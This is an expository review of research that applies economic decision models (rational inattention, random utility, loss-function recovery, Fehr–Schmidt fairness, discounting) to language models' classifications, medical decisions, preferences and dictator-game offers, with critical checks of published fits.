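Because the reward depends on V, the stakes do not shrink as the text becomes more distorted. The model therefore represents the 74% case from the example, in which the network reads the damaged text as well as the clean text. The formulas imply that the network matches V equally often at every noise level, until so much hate speech is hidden that it stops reading.

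However, the one-sided distortion changes the numbers. With λ = 0.455 and a hiding rate of 20%, accuracy for the original label is 81%, but it would be 79% if the reward depended on the original label. With 400 comments per noise level, sampling error is nearly as large as this difference, so it would be hard to tell which reward fits better.

The network in the model also leans towards "not hate speech" as more comments look harmless. This assumes the network has access to the hiding rate. Dean and Neligh told their participants how likely each state was, but Zhao and Abdi do not mention telling the language models how many comments were hateful or hidden.

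Even with that information, people only partly behaved as the formula predicts. Under a mutual-information cost, the revealed posteriors should stay the same when the prior changes moderately. Dean and Neligh found that this held when they raised the probability of one state from 50% to 60%, but not when they raised it to 75% or 85%. With the hiding rates that Zhao and Abdi estimate, the share of comments that look harmless rises from 50% to 78%.

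### What the rationality test requires

Before fitting the model, Zhao and Abdi checked whether the answers satisfy NIAS. They did not test NIAC, because in their model distortion changes only the prior of V, and the general theory allows information costs to change with the prior in any way. This reasoning holds only if distortion doesn't also make V harder to perceive.

Since V is hidden, the paper tests NIAS at the worst possible hiding rate, q = 1. The inequality then requires the network to flag hateful comments at least three times as often as harmless ones. GPT-5.2 flagged them 4.8 to 10.5 times as often and passed at every noise level. The other three models showed no significant violation. Any classifier that recognises a fair share of hate speech and seldom flags harmless comments would also pass, so passing is weak evidence of rational inattention.

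### The fitted parameters

The fit has six parameters. Each of the four language models has its own ratio r/λ, and all four share α and β. Zhao and Abdi chose the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the 44 observed accuracies and the predicted ones. The values of λ below assume r = 1.

| Language model | r/λ | λ | Clean-text accuracy that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.791 | 0.559 | 86% |
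| GPT-5.2 | 1.601 | 0.625 | 83% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 1.469 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 1.171 | 0.85 | 76% |

The estimates for the noise are α = 0.556 and β = 1.042.

Zhao and Abdi interpret a higher λ as a higher cost of reading and analysing the text, and present it as a more concise summary than accuracy. But on clean text, λ is accuracy expressed in another unit, as the last column shows. It ranks the models in the same order as their fitted accuracy curves. It also can't distinguish a model with a high information cost from one that processes the text thoroughly but labels it differently from the crowd workers.

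Zhao and Abdi judge the fit by plotting predicted and observed accuracies together, and describe the agreement as close. They do not report the sum of squared errors, confidence intervals or a comparison with a simpler model. An obvious baseline would give each language model its own clean-text accuracy and use a shared decline of the form α × p^β. This baseline would also have six parameters, but it would not need a theory of attention. For GPT-5.2, the fitted economic model is almost a straight line in q, so the baseline would probably produce very similar curves.

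For GPT-5.2 the paper also prints the error tables, which makes it possible to check the fit. The last column below comes from inserting the published parameters into the model:

| Noise level p | Harmless comments correct | Hateful comments correct | Observed accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.2 | 85.0% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
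| 0.3 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.4 | 84.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 71.8% |
| 0.6 | 89.0% | 77.0% | 83.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.7 | 87.0% | 69.0% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.8 | 93.5% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 47.0% | 68.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.0 | 98.0% | 21.0% | 59.5% | 56.4% |

The model's predicted accuracy for GPT-5.2 is too low at every noise level, by 8 percentage points on average and by 14 at p = 0.6. Raising GPT-5.2's r/λ would reduce all of these errors without changing the predictions for the other language models, so the published parameters cannot be the least-squares solution for these data. The parameters and the error tables may come from different samples, or one of them may contain a mistake.

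The parameters also imply that Gemini-2.0 should label every comment "not hate speech" when the distortion alters every word, which would be easy to check. The hiding rate is then 56%, and at Gemini-2.0's λ, reading the text is no longer worthwhile once more than 53% of the hate speech is hidden.

### Is λ constant, or only assumed to be?

Zhao and Abdi use several noise levels to separate λ from the distortion. On clean text the hiding rate is zero, so accuracy there determines λ, and the decline at higher noise levels determines α and β. This works only because they assume that each language model has the same λ at all eleven levels. If λ could vary between levels, we could set the hiding rate to zero everywhere and explain GPT-5.2's whole decline by a λ that rises from 0.49 to 2.60.

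The assumption is open to doubt. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* lets the cost of information depend on the wording of job offers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The estimated cost, λ, is lowest, and close to zero, for the clearest offers, which specify both what workers have to do and how much of it. If damaged text raised λ for language models, the increase would appear in Zhao and Abdi's fit as a higher hiding rate.

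Sharing α and β among all four language models also assumes that the same distortion hides the same amount of hate speech from each of them. If one model can still read a word with scrambled letters and another can't, this can only appear in the fit as a difference in λ.

The error tables for GPT-5.2 allow a partial test that is not in the paper. In the extended model, distortion never changes the class of a harmless comment, so the row for harmless comments gives λ without any knowledge of the hiding rate. At p = 0.5, GPT-5.2 labelled 88% of the harmless comments and 54.5% of all comments "not hate speech", so

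1/λ = ln(0.88/0.12) − ln(0.545/0.455) = 1.81

and λ is 0.55. The same calculation for the other levels gives values between 0.50 and 0.66, except for 0.76 at p = 0.9. There is no clear trend, and with only 200 harmless comments per level, differences of this size could be due to chance.

This is better support for a constant λ than the fit itself. It means GPT-5.2's odds of flagging a harmless comment were about one sixth of its odds of flagging any comment, whether the text was clean or badly damaged. The hiding rate, taken from the row for hateful comments, is close to zero on clean text, 6% at p = 0.5, 29% at p = 0.8 and 56% at p = 1.

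However, a classifier without attention costs could produce the same pattern. The share of harmless comments that GPT-5.2 labelled correctly rose from 88% to 98%. In the extended model, this happens because the network takes into account that most comments now look harmless. But distortion also destroys the swear words and group names that can trigger false alarms in harmless comments, so a network with fixed standards would also flag fewer harmless comments. The same would happen if a network defaulted to "not hate speech" whenever it could not read a text.

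Human labels for the damaged comments would help distinguish between these explanations. They would measure V directly, though imperfectly, so an analyst could estimate both the hiding rate and λ at each noise level without assuming a formula for either.

### Different kinds of distortion

According to the paper's abstract, the information costs stay consistent under different kinds of distortion while the noise parameters vary. To test this, Zhao and Abdi increased the sample to 1,000 comments and compared three mixtures of the four operations. In one, 60% of the altered words had letters replaced; in another, 50% had their letters scrambled; and the third used all four operations equally, as in the first experiment.

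| | Mostly replaced | Mostly scrambled | Equal mixture | Equal mixture, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ for GPT-5.2 | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.345 | 0.625 |
| λ for GPT-3.5 | 0.416 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.559 |
| λ for Gemini-2.5 | 0.540 | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.68 |
| λ for Gemini-2.0 | 0.594 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.85 |
| α | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.439 | 0.556 |
| β | 3.06 | 2.318 | 2.606 | 1.042 |

Across the three mixtures, λ varies by 1% for Gemini-2.0, 7% for Gemini-2.5, 11% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for GPT-5.2, while α doubles from its lowest to its highest value. The order of the four models is the same in each mixture. These numbers agree with the abstract, but the paper gives no intervals for them.

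The last column is a problem because λ changed between the two experiments, even though the mixture of operations stayed the same and only the sample changed. It fell by 45% for GPT-5.2 and by 18% to 30% for the others, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 swapped ranks. The noise parameters, which are supposed to describe the distortion, changed just as much. When the distortion alters half the words, the estimated hiding rate is 27% in the first experiment and 7% in the second.

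Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this. If we treat the answers as independent, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the 400 clean comments gives a 95% confidence interval for λ of about 0.42 to 0.57. Both published values for the equal mixture, 0.625 and 0.345, lie outside it. The larger sample may contain easier comments, or the batch size may have differed. In either case, λ depends more on details of the experiment than on the kind of distortion.

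The stability across mixtures also follows largely from the design. Clean comments are identical in all three, and the model's accuracy on them depends only on λ. Light distortion changes little, because with these values of α and β the hiding rate is at most 2% when the distortion alters up to 30% of the words. About four of the eleven noise levels are therefore practically the same in every mixture, which constrains λ to similar values. GPT-5.2's λ of 0.345 to 0.399 corresponds to an accuracy of between 92% and 95% on clean text, and there is no reason for that accuracy to depend on how other copies of the comments are distorted.

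A stricter test would estimate λ only from heavily distorted text and compare it across mixtures. Zhao and Abdi suggest using the model to forecast performance under new noise conditions, so they could also fit the parameters to some noise levels and predict the accuracy at the rest. In the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Content Moderation Takes a Lesson from Economics* (2026), Zhao says such models can help online platforms identify when a person needs to review a comment. For that purpose, the platform needs to know how accuracy falls as text becomes harder to read, which it could measure directly without estimating λ.

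## Recovering a language model's loss function from its beliefs and choices

Zhao and Abdi attribute a language model's mistakes to damaged text and the effort of reading it. But a language model can also give different answers to the same undamaged question, because it samples its words at random. The random utility model represents this variation by adding a random term to the utility of each action. If the analyst also asks the language model how likely each state is, they can use the random utility model to estimate the language model's loss function.

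### Utility plus noise

The agent takes whichever action has the highest utility once the random term is included. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer right tail, the probability of each action has the logit form:

P(action) = exp(−expected loss / β) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

Here β sets the size of the random terms.

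Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of being ill, a missed illness costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. The answer "not ill" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and the answer "ill" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With β = 1, the probability of answering "ill" is

exp(−0.8) / [exp(−0.8) + exp(−1.8)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−1)] ≈ 0.73

If the losses were 90 and 10 and β were 10, the exponents, and hence the probability, would be the same. The data therefore determine the losses only relative to the noise. An agent that answers "ill" 99% of the time may face larger losses or may just be less noisy.

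Users can often control part of a language model's noise by choosing its *temperature*. For a one-word answer, doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of the odds. The 73% above would fall to 62%, and an analyst who kept β at 1 would conclude that both losses had halved. Their ratio would still be 9 to 1, so it makes sense to report ratios.

### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Consider an agent without noise that treats a patient once the risk exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, treating and not treating must have the same expected loss. Treating is a mistake 90% of the time and not treating is a mistake 10% of the time, so

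0.9 × cost of a false alarm = 0.1 × cost of a missed case

An agent with a threshold of 10% acts as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. In general, a threshold of 1/(r + 1) implies that a missed case is r times as bad. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use this formula to write equivalent instructions for language models, pairing ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19 with thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

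The ratio compares the two states by how much more loss the wrong action causes than the right one. If treatment has side effects that are equally bad for ill and healthy patients, the same 10% threshold means that an untreated illness is ten times as bad as the side effects. If the side effects count as one unit of loss, treating an ill patient reduces the loss by nine units, and treating a healthy one increases it by one.

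Noise turns the threshold into a curve. With costs of 9 and 1, the probability of treatment is:

| Risk | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 73% | 98% |
| 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

The risk at which both actions are equally likely gives the ratio of the losses, and the steepness of the curve gives their size relative to the noise.

A doctor can also postpone the decision. If deferring has a loss of 0.5, an agent with these losses and no noise defers whenever the risk is between 5.6% and 50%. If deferring has a loss of more than 0.9, the agent never defers, because the better of the other two decisions has an expected loss of at most 0.9, reached at the 10% threshold.

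### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models had to judge whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The data for heart disease and diabetes came from real patients and survey respondents. For fever and crying, clinicians specified how likely different symptoms and conditions are to occur together.

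The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a patient in words and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask whether the language model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the former counts as deferring.
3. Find the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that make the observed decisions most likely under the logit formula, with β fixed at 1.
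4. Compare each decision with that of a rational agent that has the same stated probability and the fitted costs, but no noise.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the language models what the costs should be, both in general and for individual patients. The table shows how often the actual decisions matched those of the rational agent with each set of costs:

| Language model | Fitted costs | Costs stated in general | Costs stated per patient |
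|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the language models have a substantial but imperfect degree of internal consistency. The degree is hard to judge because the paper does not report how often a much simpler rule, always giving the most common answer, would match their choices. In some tasks the language models almost always deferred. A loss function that penalises deferral very little reproduces such behaviour almost perfectly, without any trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. This may explain the highest single-task score, 98.6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes.

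### Do language models know their own loss function?

The language models' stated losses match their decisions much less well than the fitted losses do. The models often state a higher loss for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions imply. Yamin and colleagues take this as evidence that language models cannot reliably describe the goals behind their decisions.

The wording of the questions weakens this conclusion. The general question asks for help designing a clinical decision support system, and asks what the relative costs *should* be. A doctor could honestly say that missing a heart condition should count 20 times as much as a false alarm and still not act that way. The question also describes deferral as sending the patient for further testing, whereas the decision task only asks whether the language model "can" make a decision. Someone might assign a low cost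 to further testing and still feel able to decide without it.

The fitted costs also have an advantage, because they are chosen to suit the observed decisions. Even so, in 4 of the 16 combinations of language model and task, at least one set of stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. For Llama on heart disease, the costs stated per patient matched 68% of decisions and the fitted costs only 49.5%. This can happen because the fit maximises the likelihood of the decisions under the logit formula, not the number of matches. So when the fitted costs match poorly, another loss function may still match better.

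### Changing the loss function by instruction

Yamin and colleagues then put specific costs into the prompt and estimated the loss function again from the new decisions. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so if a language model's original ratio is 2 and the instructed ratio is 8, a new ratio of 4 counts as halfway.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5's ratios with high reasoning were the most likely to move between 80% and 120% of the way to the target. With minimal reasoning, its ratios tended to fall short, while Llama's tended to overshoot. DeepSeek's were the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

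A harder test of the fitted loss function is whether it predicts how much an instruction will help. Yamin and colleagues simulated a rational agent that keeps the language model's stated probabilities but switches from the fitted costs to those requested in the instruction. The predicted reduction in loss correlated at 0.56 with the actual reduction, so the prediction accounts for about 31% of the variation. This is evidence for the method because the prediction uses only behaviour from before the instruction.

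Replacing the requested costs with costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91. But this calculation uses the decisions whose effect it is meant to predict, so it shows that the logit model can describe the new behaviour but not that anyone could have predicted it.

When the researchers instead gave the language models the true probability of illness, the method failed to predict the result. If the probability corrected only the models' beliefs, a rational agent with the original costs and the true probabilities should predict the improvement, but the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only after the researchers also fitted new costs. The language models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

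Giving a language model its own stated probability had a similar effect. When Yamin and colleagues copied that probability from the separate conversation into the decision prompt, the share of decisions that matched the rational agent rose from 74.6% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and from 73.1% to 94.5% for DeepSeek. If the models had already been basing their decisions on that probability, repeating it should have changed nothing. Either these models do not fully use the probability they would state, or seeing a number makes them treat the task as a calculation.

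### Are stated probabilities beliefs?

The main objection to the method is that the probability a language model states when asked may be just text, with no connection to what determines its decisions. Training could also distort the stated probability without changing the decisions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests for this, using the same language models and medical tasks. One checks whether the decision contains information about the patient that the stated probability lacks. Suppose a language model gives 100 patients a 30% risk and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of these 40 are actually ill, but only 10 of the other 60 are, the diagnoses contain information about who is ill that the stated 30% leaves out.

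The other test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that data pass both tests if and only if some nearly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and behave the same way. Unlike the test for image classifiers with free utilities, this one is easy to fail because the beliefs are part of the data.

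All 16 combinations of language model and task failed the information test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. In the direction test, 9 combinations passed clearly, 6 were borderline, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

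A language model may have beliefs even if it fails the information test. A person who rounds "27%" and "33%" to "30%" would fail it too. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat the stated probability as one noisy measurement of a hidden number. They asked nine language models for 16 different outputs about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The outputs included probabilities, bets and decisions with specified costs. They inferred a single number for each case from some of these outputs and used it to predict the others.

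For the most capable language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best language models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Less capable language models were much less predictable.

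In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given their stated estimates of success, even when those estimates were inaccurate.

Smolin and Wilder also found a source of noise that affects the earlier method. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the two answers may rest on different reasoning, which could account for some of the mismatches with the rational agent. This noise seems to have little effect on the estimated costs, since averaging five stated probabilities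 per patient changed the cost ratios by less than 2%.

#### What prediction can and cannot justify

A possible reply to the objection is that the fit needs only a quantity that predicts choices, whether or not it counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder cite a school of philosophy that holds that having beliefs and desires means being predictable in this way, but they do not rely on it. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), require a language model's beliefs to be coherent but argue that coherence alone is not enough to identify them.

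A language model's stated beliefs can predict its decisions well and still give the wrong ratio of losses. Suppose a model treats patients when it believes the chance of disease is above 20%, but always states half the probability it believes. An analyst using the stated probabilities would find a threshold of 10% and conclude that the model treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, when the correct figure is four. The halved probabilities carry the same information as the actual beliefs and rise with them, so they pass both of the tests that Yamin and colleagues propose. They also predict every decision as well as the actual beliefs do.

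Yamin and colleagues checked how errors in the stated probabilities affect their estimates. Random errors of about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But random errors partly cancel, whereas consistently understating risk shifts every threshold in the same direction. The fitted ratio is therefore best read as a link between a language model's stated probabilities and its choices. It measures the loss the language model assigns to an outcome only if those probabilities are on the right scale.

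### Budget choices

Other methods avoid the problem by stating each option's consequences in the question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. In a typical risk task, the agent splits 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and a coin flip determines which one pays out. A score based on Afriat's theory equals 1 if some utility function explains all of the agent's choices. GPT-3.5's average scores were above 0.997, higher than people's, but depended on the wording of the task. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tests used only two goods and few budgets, so tests with more of both might find more contradictions. It also reports that assigning a language model a role such as "economist" substantially lowers consistency, and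 that choices in moral tasks vary between models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked much broader questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% decline in global poverty, and had language models choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders. The questions involve no hidden state to form beliefs about, and the choices have no consequences, so the paper describes the answers as *stated* preferences.

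They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x 84% of the time. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations changes nothing, so the scale is again arbitrary.

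Larger language models gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

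These results also hold in newer systems. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replicates the finding that coherence rises with capability, using different outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The meaning of this coherence is less clear. A small language model may contradict itself because it misunderstands the descriptions, so the trend could reflect better reading as well as more definite values. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger language models have similar utilities, and they suggest overlapping training data as the cause. A language model that reproduces common opinions from its training text would also have a coherent ranking. A ranking also need not guide action, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*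 argues.

#### Exchange rates between lives

In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They obtained such rates by fitting a curve for each country that gives the utility of N lives as a × ln N + b.

This calculation can turn a moderate preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose a language model chooses one life in country J over one life in country U 72% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.58 if the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(0.58 / a). With a = 1, one life in J is worth 1.8 lives in U. With a = 0.25, it is worth about 10. The less attention the language model pays to the number of lives, the more extreme its values appear. (These figures are fictional.)

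*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticises forcing a language model to choose between two options. The paper compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint lets the model value lives equally, with a four-point scale without one. A hierarchy of countries appeared on the four-point scale, which the paper presents as an example of how forced choices can manipulate an evaluation.

Mazeika and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. They noticed that language models without a clear preference often choose "A" regardless of which outcome it stands for. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference in the fit. Averaging also improved predictions of held-out choices, as expected if the habit expresses indifference.

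Forced choices can therefore reveal indifference, but this doesn't explain why the formats disagree. A neutral option may hide a real tendency if training has taught the language model to say that all lives are equal. Without a neutral option, a slight tendency can become a ranking, and the exchange-rate formula can then magnify it.

#### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also used linear probes to look for utilities inside the networks. A *linear probe* predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text. The researchers recorded the activations for each outcome and trained probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility. In larger language models, the probes predicted held-out choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. The researchers conclude that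 the activations contain representations of utility.

The probes show that the activations contain enough information to predict the choices, but not that the network uses this information to choose. Any network that understands the descriptions must represent an asteroid strike differently from a gift of $500,000, and a probe could rank outcomes by such differences. Mazeika and colleagues changed the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B by further training, which raised its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. But this training targeted the answers, not the activations that the probes had identified. A more direct test would shift the activations for one outcome in the direction that a probe associates with higher utility, and check whether the model then chooses that outcome more often.

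## Whether inferred preferences survive a change of setting

Fitted utilities can predict more than 90% of a language model's choices on held-out questions from the same questionnaire. To rely on them elsewhere, we need to know whether they still predict the model's choices when the wording or the task changes.

### Three meanings of stability

A useful test of stability has to be one that an inferred preference can fail:

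1. Estimate a utility function in one environment.
2. Freeze it and use it to predict choices in another environment.
3. Compare its errors with those of two other predictors: a utility function refitted to the new environment, and a simple rule without any economics, such as repeating the average choice from the old environment.

The preference has survived if the frozen utility function does almost as well as the refitted one and clearly better than the simple rule.

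Two weaker claims often take the place of the claim that inferred preferences survive a change of setting. The first is that choices are consistent within each environment, so some utility function fits them. The second is that the estimated parameters have similar values in different environments.

For example, suppose a language model books hotel rooms, and a room with a view costs more than one without. An analyst describes the same choice in two wordings and records how often the language model books the view. (The figures are fictional.)

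| Extra price of the view | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Wording B | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

Both rows fit the logit formula perfectly with β = 10, so the choices are consistent within each wording. But the view is worth $30 under wording A and $10 under wording B, and when the utility function inferred from wording A is used to predict choices under wording B, its predictions are off by an average of 31 percentage points. A rule that ignores the price and always predicts 50%, the overall share under wording A, has the same average error.

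Similar parameters don't guarantee good predictions either. Suppose β is only 0.5 and the view is worth $30 under one wording and $28 under the other. If the view costs $29, the language model books it 88% of the time under the first wording and 12% under the second.

Comparing VGG16's utilities across training schedules, or language models' information costs across kinds of distortion, only tests whether parameter values are similar.

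### Dividing a pot of money

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten freely downloadable language models play the *dictator game*. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. B receives that share if B accepts, but A keeps everything if B refuses, so A earns most by offering nothing.

They described the offers with the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

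utility = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α is A's aversion to getting more than B, and β is A's aversion to getting less. (Fehr and Schmidt use the two letters the other way round, and this β is not the noise parameter above.) As long as A offers less than half, each extra percentage point offered reduces A's share by one point and narrows the gap with B by two. Without noise, A therefore offers half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

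After conversion from logarithms, the estimates of α range from 1.5 to 3.7 for eight language models, compared with about 0.4 for people. Llama 4 Maverick has an α of 0.17. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so there was no variation from which to estimate α.

Cook and colleagues call these preferences consistent because the offers do not depend on the size of the pot. They also consider the noise small, but if Phi 4 chooses among eleven offers from 0% to 100% of the pot, their estimates imply that it offers exactly half only about 42% of the time.

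The offers also depend on how the prompt describes the game. These are the average offers that the paper's regressions imply when the prompt does not ask for reasons:

| Language model | Advises player A | Divides the pot with the user | Plays as "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
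| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

The low offers in the first column are weak evidence of unstable preferences, because only the advice prompt adds that player A wants as many points as possible. Mistral Small 3.1 may be following that instruction. The other two prompts state no goal and have identical payoffs, yet the model's offer rises from 16% to 44% between them.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as other transactions with the same payoffs. In a version where a landlord could offer a tenant a lower rent, OLMo 2's offers fell from about 53% to 22% and Phi 4's from 52% to 16%, while Gemma 3's rose from 0% to 13%. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in a version about currency trading.

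A frozen Fehr–Schmidt utility function fails here because it depends only on payoffs, so it predicts the same offers however the game is presented. For the same reason, it cannot do better than a rule that copies the old offers. Changing the size of the pot doesn't distinguish them either, since both predict the same share.

A game that doubles whatever A gives away would distinguish Fehr–Schmidt preferences from a learned habit of splitting things in half. Payoffs in this game are equal when A gives away a third of the pot, which is the offer the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts for any α above 1/3. A language model with only the habit would still offer half.

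The researchers also shifted the offers by changing the networks' activations. They took the difference between the activations for prompts describing a "rationally optimizing agent" and those for prompts describing a "fair and equitable agent". They added this difference, called a *control vector*, to the activations while the language model played. Adding it in one direction moved offers towards zero, and adding it in the other moved them towards half. Gemma 3's offers also moved towards half, but only at extreme strengths.

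These shifts are reported as distributions of about 100 answers at each steering strength, with no average effect, so the effect of the control vectors is hard to compare with that of rewording. The vectors came from the currency-trading version and still worked in the original game, so something carried over between the settings, although steering a choice in this way is easier than predicting it.

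### Patience in a job search

In another task, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer each day and can either accept it permanently or collect unemployment benefit and wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues used the lowest wage that a language model accepts to calculate its *discount factor*, the value today of a dollar paid in the next period.

This model is easier to reject than the previous one, which can reportedly explain essentially any behaviour. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost every offer, so hardly any of its choices fitted the model. The other language models' average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even for the same language model and wording.

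Describing the task as the sale of a financial asset instead of a job search lowered Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor from 0.64 to 0.18 and raised Phi 4's from 0.20 to 0.58, other conditions being equal.

These numbers probably don't measure patience. In every version, the language model is told to maximise its total income or score, so the only reason to value later income less is the chance that the game ends. A low estimate may only mean that the language model is bad at working out how long to wait. For Phi 4, the estimate also falls by 0.21 when the benefit rises by one standard deviation, although patience should not depend on the benefit.

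### Asking for the same value in two ways

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a logit model to infer the value of a view from a language model's choices. Researchers can also ask the model for a dollar amount directly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such amounts agree with each other.

Six language models received a short description of a customer's preferences and two types of question. For the first type, the model had to state the most the customer would pay for an item. For the second, it was given two items with their prices and had to state how much the price of the second item would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between the two.

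Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a language model answers that the customer would pay up to $300 for flight X and $360 for flight Y. Flight Y should then be the better offer until its price rises by $60. If the language model answers $25 when asked directly how large that rise would be, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. The answers can still be transitive, because flight Y is the better offer at $250 either way, so this test is stricter than a test of transitivity.

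It is also a frozen prediction, since the values from one type of question have to predict the answers to the other. Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times per language model and grouped them into nine combinations of customer and product type. The table shows how many groups no single set of values could fit, the typical error of the best-fitting values as a percentage of the price, and how the two types of question compare:

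| Language model | Inconsistent groups | Error, flights | Error, hotels | Pairs where the two types disagree | Pairs where the preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 2.1% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 3.0% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 4.9% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
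| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 5.0% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

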